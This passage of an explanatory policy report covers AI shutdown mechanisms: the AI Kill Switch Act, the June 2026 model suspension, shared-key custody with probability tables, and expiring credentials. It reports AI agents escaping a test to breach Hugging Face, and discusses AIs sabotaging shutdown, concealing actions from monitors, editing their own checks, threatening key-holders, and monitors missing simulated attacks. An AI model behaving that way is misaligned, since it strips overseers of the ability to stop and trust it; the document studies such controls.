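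An independent custodian resembles an escrow company, except that it holds the means to stop a system instead of a copy for restarting it. It could act after a vendor closed, but it would need its own funding and someone to tell it when an agent had gone wrong.

OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but a firm with a dozen employees has no security team to respond to the alerts.

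### How the US government switched off two models

In June 2026, the US government caused two models to be shut down without any law written for that purpose. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a directive on June 12 told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Agents that depended on them lost their model abruptly, whereas a normal retirement would have come with at least 60 days' notice.

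Legally, this was a licensing requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models, including to any foreign person. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

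### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill to create an explicit shutdown power. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. They also cited the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill was introduced.

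The July 13 draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu posted, applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A large enough seller of agents could therefore be covered even if it had never trained a model. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

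These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as graduated measures such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup.

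The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count, if they happen outside structured testing:

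- The system, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If it received an order, it would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. Because the weights would be preserved, a shutdown under the bill would not destroy the model, and investigators could still study it.

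The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It had twelve cosponsors by October 19, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it, although Lieu will by then hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

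### Does the bill reach closed companies, open weights and copies?

The bill does little about a developer that has dissolved. If a company earned $500 million in 2026 and went bankrupt in 2027, the department could presumably order whoever was running its servers to shut them down. After the company dissolved, nobody would be left to receive an order or pay a fine.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting an expensive open-weight model would seem to meet every condition in the bill, so the department could order it to stop. The department could not use the bill against a hobbyist or a small host with a copy. It would, however, have to consider how developers release their weights when it updated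 the bill's definitions each year.

Shutting down copies on another company's servers may require a separate order. AWS kept offering Claude Opus 4.1 after Anthropic retired it, and an order to Anthropic alone might not have stopped AWS. The department could issue an order to AWS only if AWS itself met the revenue test. The bill allows investigations abroad where other laws permit them, but it gives the department no obvious way to make a foreign host obey. The EU's withdrawal powers have a similar weakness.

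The bill may not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, which the bill excludes, and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers systems offered to others. Arguably, the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

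The emergency power does not cover ordinary orphaned agents such as the furniture maker's invoice agent, which will never cause $100 million in damage. The bill could still help indirectly, because it would require a large model company to be able to suspend just the account through which a forgotten agent was causing trouble.

### California's bill and Microsoft's draft

Under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down promptly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Because this requirement applied before training, it would have covered unreleased models that the federal bill leaves out, like the one in the Hugging Face breach. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down resources that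 a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

Microsoft has approached shutdown through the model's behaviour. In September 2026, THE Journal reported on the company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Even a model that follows such a code needs someone to tell it to stop, so the code would not shut down an agent that everyone had forgotten.

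### Shared custody

If one company holds the only key to a stop command, nobody can use the command after that company closes. Giving copies of the key to five parties solves this, but then any one of them, or a thief with one copy, can stop the agent. Under shared custody, stopping the agent requires any m of n key-holders to act together. The agent's host might accept a stop command only if it carried valid digital signatures from three of five holders.

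If each holder is independently available with probability a, the chance that at least m of them can act is

P(stop) = Σ C(n, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from n. With three of five holders and 90% availability, the chance of having exactly three is 7.3%, exactly four 32.8%, and all five 59.0%. Together, that is 99.1%.

The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful stop. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, the chance of compromising at least three is about 0.1%.

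| Holders needed | Chance that a needed stop succeeds | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 90% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 59.0% | Almost zero |

Requiring three of five holders to agree is better than relying on a single holder, both for preventing abuse and for making sure a needed shutdown happens. Requiring all five would make abuse almost impossible, but a needed shutdown would fail about 40% of the time.

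These figures assume that the holders are independent, which may not be true. If all five sign in through the same cloud service, and it has a 5% chance of being down when they need it, the chance of a successful stop falls to about 94%. If one forged report has a 2% chance of fooling all five, the risk of a wrongful stop rises to about 2.1%, some 18 times the figure in the table. One government could also pressure all five if they were in the same country.

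Key holders can also die, go out of business or lose their keys. If each of five holders has a 10% chance of dropping out every year and nobody replaces them, the chance that at least three are left after five years is about 67%. For an agent that may outlive its owner, a rule for replacing holders is as important as the number of keys.

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum proposal, describes shutting off access to an AI by destroying pieces of a shared key rather than combining them. Developers would train and run a powerful AI entirely on encrypted data, and a quorum of secret custodians would have to take part in every exchange with it. If the AI misbehaved, the custodians would destroy enough pieces of the key to prevent a quorum. With a three-of-five key, destroying three pieces would leave only two, and nobody could communicate intelligibly with the system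 again.

The proposal's author admits that this would require enormous computing power and create a bottleneck, since the custodians would have to handle every question and answer. Commenters added that people are the weakest part, because an AI might threaten enough key-holders or persuade everyone it was harmless until they depended on it. One commenter thought that a physical switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would work nearly as well.

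Collecting three approvals also takes time, during which a runaway purchasing agent could keep placing orders. A solution is to let any one holder pause an agent for a day but require three to stop it permanently. A compromised holder could then cause a day's disruption, so each might be allowed only one pause without the others' agreement.

### Authority that expires

All these switches depend on someone deciding to use them. An agent with expiring authority instead stops unless someone renews its permission to act.

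Suppose the furniture maker's suppliers issue credentials to the purchasing agent that last 30 days. A week before they expire, the manager receives a request to confirm that the firm still needs the agent. If she confirms, the suppliers issue new ones. If nobody answers, the credentials expire and the agent can no longer order anything.

Access that expires unless someone renews it suits orphaned agents because it ends even if nobody knows they exist. If the founder dies and the workshop closes at a random point in the 30-day renewal period, the agent loses access after 15 days on average and 30 days at most. At one $2,000 order each weekday, it could spend up to about $44,000 in 30 days. Weekly renewal would reduce that maximum to $10,000.

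But short renewal periods cause more accidental stops. If the manager misses 2% of reminders, weekly renewal has about a 65% chance of stopping a useful agent at least once a year, compared with 4% for renewal every six months. If her deputy also receives the reminders and independently misses 2%, the risk with weekly renewal falls to about 2% a year.

The renewal has to come from a person. A script that renews the credentials automatically would defeat the purpose, and so would an agent with access to the manager's email. The service that issues the credentials should also enforce the deadline, because an agent that can edit its own code could remove a check placed there.

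A self-funding agent can avoid expiring credentials by using services that don't require them, but it still needs chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating license". If it expired, everything on the chip would stop, including an agent running on open weights. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to tamper with, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Older chips without the mechanism would presumably keep working.

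Automatic expiry is dangerous when stopping an agent can hurt someone. An agent might, for example, monitor patients' oxygen levels at home overnight and call a nurse if a level drops. If the clinic's administrator misses a renewal, the agent shuts down, and the patients may assume all is well because nobody has called.

For an agent like this, a missed renewal should set off an alarm and stop it from accepting new patients. It should keep monitoring its existing patients until a person confirms that someone else has taken over. If the clinic had closed, the agent could wait forever for that confirmation, so a hospital or health authority would need a duty to answer the alarm.

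### Political abuse, sabotage and false confidence

A government with the power to shut down dangerous models could also use it against companies it dislikes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the June order, its reasons or its legal basis. Some people suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order also made AI developers and their customers worry about the government's willingness to intervene. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

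The AI Kill Switch Act would be an improvement because it lists grounds for an order and provides for court review and a report to Congress, but some grounds are very broad. The grounds of concealment and loss of control require no actual harm, and a program that pursues an unintended goal could be merely faulty. The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again. A stronger safeguard would be to have shutdown orders lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended them.

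CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that a compulsory kill switch is a weakness that attackers will exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994, researchers found a flaw that let others abuse that access. The article warns that attackers could use a kill switch to disable AI in banks, power grids and water systems, and that foreign governments might avoid American agents for the same reason.

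This objection is weaker for hosted models, because their developers can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would leave the controls with the company rather than give officials direct access. The danger would be greater with a switch built into every chip or agent, since one stolen key might stop thousands of systems at once. Shared custody would reduce that risk, provided the holders were independent.

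A switch can also make people careless if they assume it will work. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the bill would still depend on companies' cooperation, and that future models might learn to bypass a switch. Staff may also not know when to use the switch. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the company's monitoring missed half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

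These are good reasons not to rely on a switch alone, but a company without one would be worse off when its monitoring caught a problem. Regular drills would show whether the switch works. The bill would make the department check compliance after an order, but it does not require drills beforehand. The furniture maker could run a drill one quiet Friday by asking the deputy to stop the purchasing agent without the manager's help, then checking on Monday whether the agent had ordered any timber.
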